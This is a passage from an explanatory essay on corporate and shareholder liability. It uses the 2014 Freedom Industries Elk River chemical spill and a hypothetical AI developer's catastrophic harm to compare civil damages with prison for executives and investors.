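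On 9 January 2014, a Freedom Industries tank leaked about 10,000 gallons of a coal-cleaning chemical into the Elk River in West Virginia, just upstream of Charleston's water intake. Around 300,000 people had to stop using their tap water for days, and hundreds went to hospital. Freedom filed for bankruptcy eight days later.

Its president, Gary Southern, pleaded guilty to pollution offences that required only negligence. He received 30 days in prison and a $20,000 fine. One former owner also received 30 days, and other managers and former owners received probation. The spill disrupted far more lives than the peanut outbreak, but prosecutors did not establish a comparable deception, and the prison terms were hundreds of times shorter.

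Most of the victims' compensation came from other companies. Residents and businesses reached a settlement worth up to $151 million with the local water company, which they accused of failing to prepare for a spill, and with Eastman, which made the chemical. Freedom had only about $3 million in insurance.

Shareholder liability would have added a solvent defendant, though perhaps the wrong one. On 31 December 2013, nine days before the leak, Freedom's owners sold it for about $20 million to Chemstream, a holding company controlled by a coal businessman from Pennsylvania. The date that determines which shareholders are liable would have fallen after the sale, so Chemstream would have owed the damages Freedom couldn't pay, and its owner would have owed whatever Chemstream couldn't pay. The previous owners, who had let the tank decay, would have kept the money from the sale.

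The rule would still have affected the old owners through the sale price. A buyer who might owe $100 million for a leak has a strong reason to examine the tanks before signing, and to demand repairs, a discount or a promise of reimbursement. Under limited liability, Chemstream risked only its purchase price. A controller liability rule based on who was in control at the time of the careless act could have reached the sellers directly. Criminal law did reach them, because it punishes conduct regardless of who owned the company later.

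### A chief executive, an investor and an index fund

The hypothetical AI developer worth $1 trillion did $2 trillion of harm and left $1.8 trillion unpaid. Suppose its chief executive owns 1% of the company and has $2 billion of other property, and its largest investor is a technology company that owns 27%. Suppose also that an index fund has 0.5% of its assets in the developer's shares.

| | Chief executive | Largest investor | Index fund |
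|---|---|---|---|
| Loses under limited liability | $10 billion | $270 billion | 0.5% of its assets |
| Also owes under the pro rata rule | $18 billion, of which she can pay $2 billion | $486 billion | 0.9% of its assets |
| Also owes under Glynn's rule | $1.8 trillion, of which she can pay $2 billion | Nothing, unless it runs the developer or has given her a guarantee | Nothing |
| Prison | Possible, if she committed a crime | Only for its own executives, if they took part | None |

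Of the three, only the chief executive would know the safety test results and be able to stop a release. Either form of civil liability would add $2 billion to her loss, a fifth more than she would lose anyway. That fraction understates the effect, because losing her last $2 billion would take her from great wealth to bankruptcy. But civil liability could take nothing more from her, and her payment would cover about 0.1% of the unpaid harm. Once she expected to lose all her money, prison would be the only remedy that could still threaten her. Prosecutors would need to show that she had committed an existing offence, such as manslaughter or fraud, which would be difficult if she had followed her safety team's advice.

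The corporate investor can't go to prison, and its executives would rarely have taken part in the decision. But it could pay victims hundreds of billions of dollars, and it may supply the developer's computers, so it can press for safety tests before any accident. Liability is therefore a more useful threat than prison for this kind of shareholder. The index fund has neither inside knowledge nor much influence. Making it liable would compensate victims and lower the share prices of dangerous companies, but threatening its staff with prison would be pointless and unjust.

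The two remedies overlap most in a company like Parnell's, where the owner makes the decisions and has little other property. Shareholder liability then raises little extra money, and the threat of prison is the main deterrent. For a wealthy parent company that controls its subsidiary, damages alone may be enough to deter it, unless its managers expect to leave before anyone discovers the harm.

Shareholder liability and imprisonment complement each other best when investors have the money to pay damages but executives have the information about the danger. A share price can reflect a danger only if investors know about it. The City of Glasgow Bank's shareholders didn't know, and the directors who had deceived them went to prison for between eight and eighteen months. A criminal penalty for deceiving investors or regulators about safety would protect the information on which shareholder liability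 depends. Shareholder liability would also cover honest mistakes, which prosecutors can't punish.

The remedies can also interfere with each other. While criminal charges are pending, executives can refuse to testify, and judges often pause the victims' lawsuits. If prosecutors threatened executives with prison for any serious accident, engineers and managers would have less reason to record their doubts or report a near miss. A conviction, however, usually helps victims in a later civil case, because the defendant can't dispute again what the prosecutors proved.

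A legislature could reduce this conflict by reserving prison for concealment, such as hiding a failed safety test, and leaving accidents to civil liability. An executive who reported a near miss would then be protecting herself from prosecution, though her company might still owe damages. Prosecutors could also act before anyone was hurt, so the threat of prison would depend on someone discovering the concealment, rather than on courts surviving a disaster or shareholders being rich enough to pay for one.
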